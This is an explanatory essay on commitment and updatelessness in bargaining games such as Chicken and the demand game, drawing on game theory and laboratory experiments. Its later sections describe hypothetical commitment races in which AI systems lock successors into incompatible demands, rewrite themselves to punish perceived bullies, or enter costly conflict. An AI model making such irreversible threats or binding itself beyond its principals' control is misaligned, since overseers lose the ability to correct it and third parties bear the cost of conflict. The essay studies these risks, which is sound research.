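# Early versus late updatelessness in bargaining and commitment races

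## The bargaining games and the idea of updatelessness

In a bargaining game, both parties prefer reaching a deal to not reaching one, but they want different deals. Either may do better by committing to a demand before hearing from the other, but if both do so, there may be no deal. Decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if it keeps acting on the plan that looked best from some earlier state of knowledge, even after learning more. Such an agent behaves much as though it had committed to that plan. Early and late updatelessness differ in how much the agent knew about its opponents at that earlier point.

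The sale of a house shows the dilemma. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. Suppose that the seller would rather sell for $16,000 than not sell, so any price in between suits both, and that they bargain by letter in a country where a signed offer is final. If the buyer's letter offering $16,000 arrives before the seller has committed to a price, the seller can only accept or refuse, and the buyer gains $4,000 if the seller accepts. If the buyer waits, the seller may send a letter insisting on $19,000, and a buyer who accepts gains only $1,000. But neither can know, when signing, whether the other has already signed. If their letters cross in the post, each has ruled out the only price the other can still accept, and the sale fails, although both would have preferred any price between $16,000 and $20,000.

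### Two games

In game theory, a player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of choices is an *equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no other available outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. An outcome can be Pareto-optimal without being an equilibrium, and vice versa.

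In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each either dares (keeps going) or swerves.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | A −0.5, B −0.5 | A −1, B 0 |
| **A dares** | A 0, B −1 | A −10, B −10 |

Macé, Clifton and Kollin used these payoffs in *Open-minded updatelessness* to study how AI systems might commit themselves, but they let the loss from mutual swerving take any value between 0 and 1. Here it is half a point, to keep the arithmetic simple.

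A driver does best to dare if the other swerves (0 instead of −0.5) and to swerve if the other dares (−1 instead of −10). Chicken therefore has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In each, one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers to be the one who dares. Mutual swerving is Pareto-optimal but not an equilibrium, because each driver would gain by daring instead. In a third equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/19. Daring and swerving then both yield about −0.53 on average, so neither driver has a reason to change, and they crash on average once in 361 meetings. In every outcome except a crash, the two payoffs add up to −1, so the drivers are contesting only how to divide that loss.

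The demand game replaces the two options with a range of possible demands. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, proposed modeling negotiation itself as a game in which each player chooses its own moves. The journal version, Nash (1953), published under the same title, dealt with situations in which threats matter. *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, by Anbarci, Rong and Roy, describes the game in two stages. The players first simultaneously announce threats, which determine the conflict outcome, or what each will get if they fail to agree. Then each simultaneously names the payoff it insists on. If the two demands are jointly feasible, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get the conflict outcome. Economists often drop the first stage and take the conflict outcome as given, as Crawford (2013) does in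 *Behavioural Economics*, his lecture slides on bargaining.

Suppose the players divide 100 and both get nothing if their demands conflict. The best response to a demand for 60 is a demand for 40, because asking for less gives up part of the 100 for nothing and asking for more leads to conflict. The same holds for any two demands that add up to exactly 100, so 50 and 50 is an equilibrium, and so is 99 and 1. All of these are Pareto-optimal. Anbarci and colleagues point to a worse equilibrium, in which both players demand everything. Neither can do better alone, because any demand gets nothing against an opponent who demands the full 100. The crossed letters in the house sale were incompatible demands in a game of this kind, since the buyer insisted on all $4,000 of the gain and the seller on $3,000 of it.

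Nash tried to reduce the number of equilibria. He argued that if the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, the equilibria converge on a single division as that uncertainty shrinks to zero. This division maximises the product of the two players' gains. When the players divide a sum of money and value each dollar equally, it is an even split. Anbarci and colleagues regard Nash's argument as suggestive and credit the economists Abreu and Pearce with formalising it more than sixty years later.

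Human bargainers sometimes fail to agree. Crawford summarises experiments that Alvin Roth and his collaborators ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Pairs of subjects had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline or get nothing. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of a cash prize, typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. When each knew only his own prize, almost all pairs split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, the subject with the smaller prize often asked for more than half and got it. Depending on the conditions, between 8 and 33 percent of pairs reached no deal. Failures were most common when both subjects knew enough to appeal to more than one idea of a fair split, or when what each side knew was not public. The subjects always knew which divisions were possible, so ignorance of the options cannot explain the failures. Crawford treats coordination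 as a central problem in bargaining, because many divisions are equilibria and the parties must come to expect the same one.

### Removing one's own options

An agent can force that expectation by making a *commitment*, a step that binds it to a course of action even if it later prefers to act otherwise. Schelling's essay is the classic account of why an agent would want to do this. He put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

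The buyer achieves little by telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit, because the seller knows that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Schelling's solution was for the buyer to make the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 including the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can verify this. The buyer has only made some of his own options worse, but the seller can no longer hope for a higher price. The equivalent in Chicken is to throw one's steering wheel out of the window in plain sight. The other driver then gets −1 by swerving and −10 by driving straight, so he swerves.

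The tactic works only if the other side sees and understands the commitment. Otherwise the buyer gives up his flexibility for nothing. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling noticed that the seller could reopen the bargaining by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Some parties can also commit more easily than others. A buyer's agent whose board of directors cannot meet again for months already has a firm limit. Union officials can stir up their members until the officials would lose their posts if they accepted a lower wage, but an employer who deals with only one union has no comparable reputation to stake.

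It is harder to say how much real bargaining works this way. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later recollection, Schelling wrote that the idea came to him as a graduate student and that he saw it borne out continually in five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. This is one practitioner's testimony, and he conceded in his 1956 essay that an observer can seldom tell whether the tactic was used deliberately or by accident.

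Schelling also considered a world where anyone can freely make a binding offer. If messages arrive instantly, the first firm offer wins. If they take time, letters can cross, and a party has an advantage if the other side knows it is out of reach, because it can't be deterred from committing by a commitment it hasn't heard of.

### Updatelessness

The buyer needed a bet because, without one, he would have conceded at the last moment. An agent that never let its later view override its earlier one would not need the bet. Decision theorists usually introduce such an agent through *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment that involves no bargaining.

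A stranger who always keeps her word and can tell how an agent is disposed to act tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid her on heads. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent will do in each situation it might face. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

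If the coin lands heads, an *updateful* agent refuses to pay. It chooses each act by its expected result given everything it has learned so far, and it knows that the $1,000 is out of reach and that paying would cost $100 for no return. The stranger can foresee this refusal, so the same agent also gets nothing on tails. An updateful agent that saw the game coming would have committed itself to paying if it had the chance in time, but without that commitment it refuses. An *updateless* agent pays even without committing beforehand. It evaluates policies from a fixed *prior*, the probabilities it held at a particular moment, and under the prior it held before the toss, paying was the best policy. Paying is therefore right *ex ante*, judged before the relevant fact is known, even though it is a loss *ex post*, judged after.

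With these sums, the policy of paying has the higher expected value as long as the stranger correctly identifies both payers and refusers more than 55 percent of the time. If her guesses were no better than chance, the agent's policy would not affect its chance of getting the $1,000, and refusing would be better from any standpoint.

Macé and colleagues write the updateless rule as a formula. The agent picks the policy σ with the highest value of

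U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is the worth of an outcome to the agent, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome, by the agent's prior, supposing that it follows σ. In Chicken, when an agent sees the other driver's move before making its own, a policy has two parts, one for each thing it might see. "Dare if the other swerves, swerve if the other dares" is one of four such policies, and "dare in either case" is another.

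The formula allows an updateless agent to learn. The agent may look at the coin, read its opponent's letters and study the market, and its acts may depend on what it learns, but it decides in advance how they will depend on it. For example, a buyer can follow the policy "offer $16,000, or $12,000 if the survey finds rot".

In most decisions, an updateless agent acts exactly as an updateful one would. The value of a policy is a sum with one part for each thing the agent might observe. If each part depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the agent can maximise the parts one at a time, which leads to the same acts that an updateful agent would choose. For example, both agents would take an umbrella when rain is forecast. Their choices differ only when what happens in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as the $1,000 on tails depends on what the agent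 would do on heads. Bargaining creates this kind of dependence whenever an opponent can foresee an agent's policy and respond to it.

### Which prior the agent freezes

An updateless agent's choices depend on when it fixed the prior it uses to evaluate policies, as the counterfactual mugging shows. If an agent decides to be updateless only after seeing the coin land heads, its frozen prior gives heads a probability of 1. It therefore values the paying policy at −$100 and refuses to pay, which is fully consistent with being updateless. An agent that froze its prior before seeing the coin pays. The two agents use the same formula and differ only in whether their prior includes the result of the toss.

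In bargaining, the most important information is about the other side, such as what it wants, what it has already committed to, and how it reacts to pressure. An agent is *early* updateless if it fixes its prior before it learns about the opponents it will bargain with, and *late* updateless if it fixes its prior afterwards. Whether an agent is early or late depends on which information is in question, so a firm might be late with respect to a supplier it has used for twenty years and early with respect to a buyer it has never met. An agent can also update on some kinds of information and not others, so there are many positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing.

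An agent can become late by reasoning as well as by observing. Suppose the game depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even instead of on a coin toss, and the stranger knows no more about the answer than the agent does when she proposes the game. Until the agent works out the digit, it is in the same position as before the toss. Once it has, it knows which case it is in, though nothing in the world has changed except its own calculation. A bargainer likewise learns about an opponent by reasoning about what that opponent is likely to demand, so an agent that wants to stay early would have to freeze its prior before it has thought very far.

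Macé and colleagues call the moment of freezing "time 0" and note that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think about what matters. They distinguish two ways in which an early prior can be poor. The agent may have badly calibrated probabilities for possibilities it has considered. Or it may never have conceived of a possibility, such as a notion of fairness its counterpart cares about, so the prior contains no probability for it. They worry that advanced AI systems might adopt updateless policies while their priors are still poor, because rivals are in a hurry to commit first.

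In the house sale, two updateless buyers can act differently if they fix their priors at different times. An early buyer fixes his before he knows anything about local sellers, and from that prior the best policy is never to pay more than $16,000. A late buyer fixes his after opening the seller's letter, which commits the seller to a price of $19,000. The late buyer takes the letter as given, pays, and is $1,000 better off, while the early buyer refuses and gets nothing. Whether the early buyer's policy was still better depends on how many other sellers never wrote such a letter because they knew he would refuse.

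## What an agent gains by committing before it learns its opponent's position

The early buyer in the house sale gains only from sellers who knew he would refuse a higher price and so never insisted on one. Every gain from early commitment comes from influencing the opponent's choice in this way. The opponent predicts how the agent would react to each possible move and picks the one that serves it best. If it expects the agent to yield to a hard demand, it makes one, so a policy of yielding encourages such demands.

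### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues study this with a game of Chicken in which one driver is a *predictor*, an opponent who foresees the agent's policy and chooses its best response to it. The predictor moves first. The agent sees the move and then makes its own. The agent has four possible policies, and the predictor works out what each would mean for it:

| The agent's policy | Predictor's payoff if it swerves | Predictor's payoff if it dares | So the predictor | Agent's payoff |
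|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve in either case | −0.5 | 0 | dares | −1 |
| Dare if the predictor swerves, swerve if it dares | −1 | 0 | dares | −1 |
| Swerve if the predictor swerves, dare if it dares | −0.5 | −10 | swerves | −0.5 |
| Dare in either case | −1 | −10 | swerves | 0 |

The predictor's choice depends only on what the agent would do if the predictor dared. The predictor loses nothing by daring if the agent would swerve, but it loses 10 points if the agent would also dare, so in that case it swerves. The agent's reply to a swerve affects only how the two drivers divide the remaining loss.

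An updateful agent makes the best reply to whatever it sees, so it follows the policy in the second row and gets −1. An agent that dares in either case gets 0. If the predictor dared, this agent would score 9 points less by daring than by swerving, but the predictor never dares against it. The updateful agent cannot get 0 by announcing that it will dare, because the predictor foresees that the agent would swerve once it saw the predictor dare.

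The agent's extra point comes entirely from the predictor, which gets −1 instead of 0, so the commitment shifts the loss to the predictor without reducing it.

The predictor acts before the agent does, but its action depends on the agent's policy. Kokotajlo (2019) explained in *The Commitment Races problem* that "first" in such games refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, each on its own timeline. In a game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if the other driver learns of it only after throwing out her own, but he can gain before he touches the wheel if she already foresees that he will throw it out. Kokotajlo was writing about agents that choose purely by expected consequences, which he called both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat they have learned about,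 whatever its history.

All of this assumes that the opponent responds to the agent's policy. If the opponent dares no matter what the agent does, the policy in the last row ends in a crash.

### What a late agent forfeits

Suppose the agent becomes updateless only after it has seen the predictor dare. Its frozen prior then gives probability 1 to the predictor having dared, whichever policy the agent considers. The updateless formula therefore gives −10 for every policy that answers daring with daring and −1 for every policy that answers it with swerving, so the agent swerves. The predictor dared because it foresaw this, and the late updateless agent ends up with the same −1 as the updateful one.

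An early agent's prior includes the belief "if my policy is to dare, the predictor will swerve". A late agent's prior instead includes "the predictor has dared", which holds whatever policy the agent chooses. The late agent reasons correctly from this prior, but its choice of policy can no longer make the predictor swerve, which was the only way that choice could have improved its payoff. An agent that could see the predictor dare and still act as its earlier self would have wished would not be late in this sense.

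The loss is 1 point per meeting of this kind, and it occurs only when the agent already knows the other driver's move. After swerving once, the agent can still adopt a policy of daring against drivers it has not met, and those who can predict its policy will swerve.

Some knowledge about an opponent does not hurt the agent in this way. If the agent learns that the other driver is a predictor, but not what the driver has done, then under the agent's prior the driver's move still depends on the agent's policy, so the agent commits to daring and gets 0. Knowledge hurts the agent when it reveals something the opponent chose in response to the agent's expected behaviour, such as the opponent's move in Chicken or the price in a seller's signed letter. Learning the cost of repairing the opponent's car does not hurt the agent, unless the opponent picked the car with this agent in mind.

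### When the opponent can misread the agent

Perfect predictors are a simplification. With real opponents, the gain from committing early depends on whether the commitment is credible and how well the opponent can read it.

A commitment is credible if the opponent believes the agent would carry it out even when doing so hurts the agent. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that separated credibility from the demand itself. Responders stated the least they would accept and chose how much they would pay if they backed down. Proposers learned both numbers before making an offer, and conceded more when backing down would have cost the responder more than the responder gained by it. Even so, responders often chose a cost too low to bind them.

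Suppose that the opponent identifies the agent's policy correctly with probability *a* and acts on what it reads. An agent committed to daring gets 0 when the opponent reads it correctly and swerves, and −10 when the opponent mistakes it for an agent that yields and both dare, so it averages −10(1 − *a*). An agent that best-responds swerves and gets −1 when the opponent reads it correctly and dares. It dares and gets 0 when the opponent mistakes it for a committed agent and swerves, so it averages −*a*. Committing is better only if 10(1 − *a*) is less than *a*, which means that *a* must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent.

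| Opponent's accuracy | Committed to daring | Best-responding |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −1 |
| 95% | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| 10/11 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| 80% | −2 | −0.8 |
| 50% | −5 | −0.5 |

The threshold rises with the number of points lost in a crash. If each driver lost 100 points instead of 10, the opponent would have to read the agent correctly more than 99 percent of the time. If each lost 2 points, 67 percent would be enough. A worse crash gives an opponent who reads the agent correctly more reason to yield, but the agent also loses more each time the opponent misreads it.

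This calculation assumes that the opponent acts on its reading. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows why that assumption matters. In its model, a leader moves first and a follower sees the leader's move with a little noise. If neither player randomizes, even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage, and the equilibria are exactly those of the game in which both move at once.

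The same reasoning applies to Chicken. If the opponent is certain that the agent yields, it treats a reading of "this agent always dares" as a mistake and dares anyway. Against an opponent that dares whatever it reads, the agent gets −10 by daring and −1 by yielding, so it yields, and the opponent's certainty turns out to be justified. This is an equilibrium whenever the opponent's reading is less than 100 percent accurate. In another equilibrium the opponent always swerves, but the agent can't bring this about by committing, because the opponent ignores the evidence of the commitment.

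The two results differ because they assume different things about what the opponent believes before it reads the agent. An opponent that reads "always dares" can swerve and lose 1 point for certain, or dare and lose 10 points if the reading is right. It should swerve if it thinks the reading has more than a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If readings are 95 percent accurate, Bayes' rule puts the chance above that level as long as the opponent already believed that at least 0.6 percent of agents are committed to daring. Bagwell's result therefore holds only if the opponent is almost sure of the agent's policy before it looks. If the opponent has met a few committed agents, or suspects that some exist, a readable commitment still works.

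*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply published in the same journal, argues that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. Once these are included, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one in which the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, provided the noise is small. A leader who randomizes gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's example, each with a signal of different quality. Experienced players did not behave as he predicted.

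A similar difficulty arises when the signal is perfect but the follower has to pay to see it. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games even a small cost of looking leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible. A follower who already knows what to expect has no reason to pay, and a leader cannot influence anyone with a move that nobody looks at. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the follower choose how precise a signal to buy and proved that an equilibrium exists in which commitment keeps its full value. An agent that wants to benefit from a commitment therefore has good reason to make it easy to inspect.

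### Why knowing more can leave an agent worse off

A person deciding alone never loses by learning something for free. Suppose a driver can cross a bridge and lose nothing, or take a detour and lose 1 point. There is a 20 percent chance that the bridge is down, in which case he loses 10 points by trying to cross. Without further information, he would lose 2 points on average by crossing, so he takes the detour and loses 1. If he can look at the bridge before choosing, he takes the detour only when the bridge is down, and loses 0.2 points on average. Looking is therefore worth 0.8 points to him. It can't leave him worse off, because he could always ignore what he sees and do what he would have done anyway.

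An agent in Chicken faces a similar choice, with the other driver's daring in place of the broken bridge. If the other driver dared 20 percent of the time regardless of what the agent did, the agent would lose 0.6 points on average by swerving without looking and 0.2 by looking first. But a predictor dares because it foresees that the agent will look and then swerve, unlike a bridge, which does not collapse because a driver plans to check it. Against a predictor, an agent that looks and best-responds gets −1, while an agent that cannot look and has settled on daring gets 0.

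An agent could look at its opponent's position and then ignore it, but this helps only if the opponent expects the agent to ignore it. An updateful agent would give way to a daring opponent, and the opponent knows this. An updateless agent with an early prior can look without harm, because its policy already fixes how it will react. An agent that cannot bind itself can partly make up for this by refusing to look, since it cannot give way to a demand it has not seen.

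*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) analyzes the advantage of committing early in the demand game, where two players, A and B, divide 100 points. B first decides whether to see A's demand before making its own. If A knows that B will see the demand, A can ask for 99, because B's best reply is to ask for the remaining 1. If A knows that B will not see it, their demands are in effect simultaneous. Any division is then an equilibrium, and Poulsen and Roos assume that the players settle on the obvious one, 50 each. Under that assumption, B gets 50 points instead of 1 by choosing not to see A's demand.

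The proof also covers the case in which A cannot find out whether B decided to look. In that case, looking and then asking for the remainder does at least as well as any other strategy B could use, whatever A demands, and sometimes does better. If B asks for 50 without looking, it gets nothing instead of 40 when A has asked for 60, and 50 instead of 70 when A has asked for 30. Refusing to look can only lose B points here, because A cannot adjust its demand to a refusal it does not know about.

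### What bargainers do in the laboratory

Poulsen and Roos tested these predictions on 254 subjects at the University of Copenhagen. The subjects played 15 rounds in fixed roles, with a new random pairing each round, and 100 points were worth about $3.60. When A could see B's decision, fewer than 40 percent of B players initially refused to look, but more than 85 percent did by the end. B players who had earned well after refusing were more likely to refuse again. When A could not see the decision, only about 10 percent of B players refused in the later rounds. The subjects learned to tell the two situations apart, but they took much longer to learn that information could hurt them.

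When A knew that B had refused to look, nearly nine in ten players on each side demanded exactly 50, and B earned 46.3 points on average. When A knew that B would look, A's average demand was 63.3 and B earned 31.2. B players chose whether to look, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the players who looked and those who refused. A control treatment in which B always saw A's demand gives a cleaner comparison. B earned 34.6 points there, compared with about 42 for all B players who could publicly refuse to look, whether or not they did.

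A players earned only about 3 points less than in the control treatment. Most of B's gain came from fewer failed deals. In the control treatment, B players often punished a large demand by asking for more than was left, and 70 percent of them did so when A demanded 80. The theory assumes that B would accept 1 point rather than nothing, but many people will not. Looking therefore hurt B less than predicted, and A had less to gain from it. When A did not know that B had refused to look, B earned 21.4 points on average, compared with 33.7 for B players who looked.

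In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of money, and the responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In the experiment in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006), the responder first fixed the lowest offer it would accept, and the proposer could see that number for free before making an offer. Any one proposer gains by looking, because the number is already fixed and the proposer can offer exactly that much. But if responders expect proposers to look, they can set high thresholds and take most of the money. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen, 2007) found the same pattern in an evolutionary model. Responders received a larger share when proposers were more likely to learn their thresholds correctly and when learning them cost less.

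In the laboratory, the harm to proposers was small. More proposers looked at the responder's threshold as the experiment went on, but most who looked refused to offer more than half, whatever the threshold was. Many others never looked. Conrads and Irlenbusch, who ran their own experiment on ignorance in bargaining, report that about a third of the proposers stayed uninformed and offered an even split. An earlier version of the paper by Poulsen and Tan (2004) also reports lower payoffs for proposers and higher payoffs for responders, though the differences were smaller than predicted. It adds that the option to look made the bargaining less efficient.

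*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports an experiment on a different kind of ignorance, in which the proposer did not know how much its offer was worth to the responder. Each of the 592 participants played once. The proposer chose between option A, which paid it €6, and option B, which paid it €4. A coin toss decided whether A gave the responder €1 and B gave €5, or the reverse. The responder always knew the result of the toss and could reject the offer, which left both with nothing.

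In the most informative case, option A gave the responder only €1. When the proposer knew this, 11 of 16 responders (69 percent) were willing to accept A, compared with 15 of 16 (94 percent) when the proposer could not know it. Proposers who could not know earned €5.69 on average, compared with €5.19 for those who did. The groups were small and the difference in acceptance was only marginally significant, but the difference in earnings was clearer.

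In another version, proposers could find out the result of the toss at no cost, and about a quarter chose not to. Responders accepted the €1 offer from 58 percent of these proposers and from 40 percent of those who had looked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing not to know helped proposers more clearly in a version where attempts to find out failed half the time, so responders could not be sure the ignorance was chosen. There, responders accepted the €1 offer from 68 percent of uninformed proposers and 40 percent of informed ones. Uninformed proposers earned €5.20, and informed ones €4.83.

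This is weaker evidence for the argument about Chicken than it may seem. A responder who cared only about money would accept €1 whether or not the proposer was informed. Ignorance helped proposers because responders were less inclined to punish someone who might not have known that the offer was unfair, but the predictor in Chicken swerves only to avoid its own loss. Not knowing how much there is to divide can also hurt a bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators offered less to opponents they knew were unaware of the full amount.

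Chlaß and Miettinen ran the closest test of commitment itself, with 288 students in Jena. Pairs divided €12 in an ultimatum game, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one treatment, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum offer, which the proposer saw. A self-interested proposer would accept €2, so the responder should commit to €10, but no responder did. When responders could commit, alone or at the same time as the proposer, their average commitment was about €6.40, slightly more than half. This was well above the minimum they set in the ordinary game, where the proposer could not see it. Responders therefore did use their power to commit, but much less aggressively than proposers in the ordinary game used the advantage of making the offer.

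Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this restraint. The payoffs suggest another reason for caution. A proposer facing a commitment to €10 gets €2 with or without a deal, so it loses nothing by refusing. If the commitment is to €9, refusing costs the proposer only €1, which is a cheap way to punish a greedy responder. By contrast, the predictor in Chicken would lose 9 points by resisting.

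## What an agent risks by committing in ignorance

The predictor in Chicken swerves because it foresees the agent's policy and would lose 9 points by daring too. But an agent that commits to daring before it knows whom it will meet may also face opponents that do not swerve.

### An opponent that always dares

An *unresponsive* opponent dares regardless of the agent's policy. Macé and colleagues call such a driver "crazy", but it need not be irrational. It may be unable to read the agent's policy, or it may have committed to daring before it could learn about the agent.

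Suppose the agent assigns probability p to meeting an unresponsive opponent and otherwise expects a predictor. If it commits to daring, it gets 0 against a predictor and −10 against an unresponsive opponent. If it best-responds, it gets −1 either way, because both opponents dare against an agent that will swerve. Committing therefore gains 1 point against a predictor but loses 9 against an unresponsive opponent, so it has the higher expected payoff only if p is below 1/10.

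The threshold falls as crashes get worse. If a crash cost 100 points, committing would be better only if p were below 1 percent. The threshold also falls if predictors sometimes misread the agent. If they read it correctly 95 percent of the time, committing is better only if p is below about 4.8 percent.

An agent cannot assume that unresponsive opponents are rare just because madness is rare. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that an agent that refuses to let its policy depend on its opponent's, for fear of exploitation, can't be very confident that the opponent reasons differently. Every agent that commits early to daring is unresponsive to the agents it meets. If one agent in eight had already done so, p would be 12.5 percent, and the others would no longer benefit from doing the same.

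An agent that has never conceived of unresponsive opponents cannot compare p with 1/10. Under its prior, every opponent is a predictor, so it values the policy of daring at 0, the best payoff in the game. If an opponent then dares, the agent observes something its prior ruled out, and it crashes unless it is willing to revise that prior after discovering a new possibility. An agent that underestimates p is better off because it can ask how wrong its estimate would have to be for the commitment to be a mistake.

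The demand-game experiment in Copenhagen shows a similar risk for people. Of the players who saw a demand for 80 points, 70 percent refused to settle for the remaining 20. Someone who had relied on the theory and committed to that demand would therefore have averaged 24 points, less than half of the 50 they would have received from an accepted even split.

### Commitments that cross

Two agents can also make incompatible commitments when each would have given way if it had seen the other's commitment in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are competing for a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands during that time, the demands add up to 120 percent, and neither successor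 can lower its own.

To see why an AI might take this risk, suppose that the whole resource is worth 100 points to each AI and that both get 0 if both lock in demands for 60. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resource evenly. If only one does, the other accepts the remaining 40. An AI that thinks the other will lock in with probability r expects 60(1 − r) points from locking in and 40r + 50(1 − r) from waiting, so locking in is better if r is below 1/5. If each AI puts the probability at 15 percent, it expects 51 points from locking in and 48.5 from waiting, so both lock in and get 0.

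Each AI here was badly wrong about the other, but conflict is possible even if their beliefs are accurate. As in Chicken, there are equilibria in which one locks in and the other waits, though the AIs have no way to tell which of them should wait. In a third equilibrium, each locks in with probability 1/5. They then come into conflict 4 percent of the time, and each averages 48 points, 2 fewer than if neither could commit.

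Larger demands make this much worse. If the AIs can lock in a demand for 90 percent, an AI that waits may be left with only 10, so locking in is better than waiting as long as r is below 4/5. In equilibrium, each AI locks in with probability 4/5, 64 percent of encounters end in conflict, and the average payoff is 18.

Each AI could commit to demanding 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center doubts this would solve the problem. If an AI is known to back down when it sees an incompatible demand, others can exploit it by demanding a lot, so each AI may decide to keep its commitment unconditional.

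An agent can be in this position without ever having chosen a specific demand such as 60 percent. The Center treats a resolution to decide updatelessly in future as a commitment, and *The Commitment Races problem* compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that goes updateless early is bound to whatever demand looks best from its prior, even with counterparts it has not yet thought about.

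### Two sincere ideas of fairness

An agent that commits only to demands it considers fair can still end up in such conflicts. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

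The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any acceptable deal. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 20 machines and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each machine is worth half a point to A and 1 point to B, but B has room for only ten. A can take up to ten machines, worth 5 points to it, and still leave B with its maximum of 10 points. Each machine A takes beyond ten raises A's payoff by half a point and lowers B's by one point. With A's payoff written first, the frontier of possible deals runs flat from (0, 10) to (5, 10), then slopes down in a straight line to (10, 0).

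Under the Nash solution, each AI gets ten machines, so the payoffs are (5, 10) and their product is 50. Moving two machines from B to A would change the payoffs to (6, 8) and lower the product to 48. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the AIs get equal payoffs, because the most either could get is 10. Each gets about 6.67 points, which takes about 13.3 machines for A and 6.7 for B (they can share a machine).

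If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 6.67 points and B demands 10. Meeting B's demand would leave A with at most 5, and meeting A's would leave B with at most 6.67. They therefore reach no deal, and each believes that it asked only for its fair share and that the other is a bully.

The two solutions disagree because B can use only ten machines. If B could use all 20, both solutions would give each AI ten. The limit rules out only deals that give B more than ten machines, and neither solution would have picked those, so the Nash solution does not change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts in A's favour because the most B could get has fallen from 20 points to 10. Both solutions are defensible. They also coincide whenever the frontier is a straight line, as it is when two parties split a sum of money and value every dollar equally. An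 AI that tested its idea of fairness only on such simple cases would find nothing wrong with it before committing.

Differing ideas of fairness do not always lead to conflict. If A had committed to the Nash solution and B to Kalai–Smorodinsky, A would ask for 5 points and B for 6.67, and both demands could be met with machines to spare. They conflict only when each AI commits to the solution that favours it. If each had picked its solution by coin toss, they would clash a quarter of the time.

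According to DiGiovanni, more capable AIs will not necessarily converge on a single idea of fairness. The success of a bargaining method depends on the counterpart, so AIs with different histories, or different expectations about their counterparts, may settle on different methods. They may also have to bargain before they are especially capable.

Kokotajlo does not claim that such wars are the default outcome, and considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies in part that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI can do so by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and the threat was harmless only because she could not carry it out. Peace among humans is therefore weak evidence about agents that can make any threat binding. Kokotajlo also notes that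 brutal threats and costly fights do occur among humans, especially under anarchy.

Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would also fall for other bad arguments, and so would be too incompetent to do harm. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it. The 60 percent example supports his caution, because an AI in that example can lock in its demand on the basis of correct arithmetic.

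### Reasonable gambles that end badly

A conflict always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. DiGiovanni argues that even intelligent agents won't necessarily reach such a deal, because the best policy ex ante may still carry some risk of a conflict that is wasteful ex post.

An agent in Chicken commits to daring when 5 percent of opponents are unresponsive and the rest are predictors. In 100 meetings, it scores 0 against the 95 predictors and loses 50 points in five crashes, while an agent that best-responds loses 100 points. Before each crash, the committed agent sees the other driver dare and, assuming predictors never misread it, can be certain that the opponent is unresponsive. It dares anyway, knowing that it will lose 9 more points than if it swerved. Its policy does better overall only because of the other 95 meetings. If the agent plays only once and meets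 an unresponsive opponent, the policy does better only in cases that did not happen.

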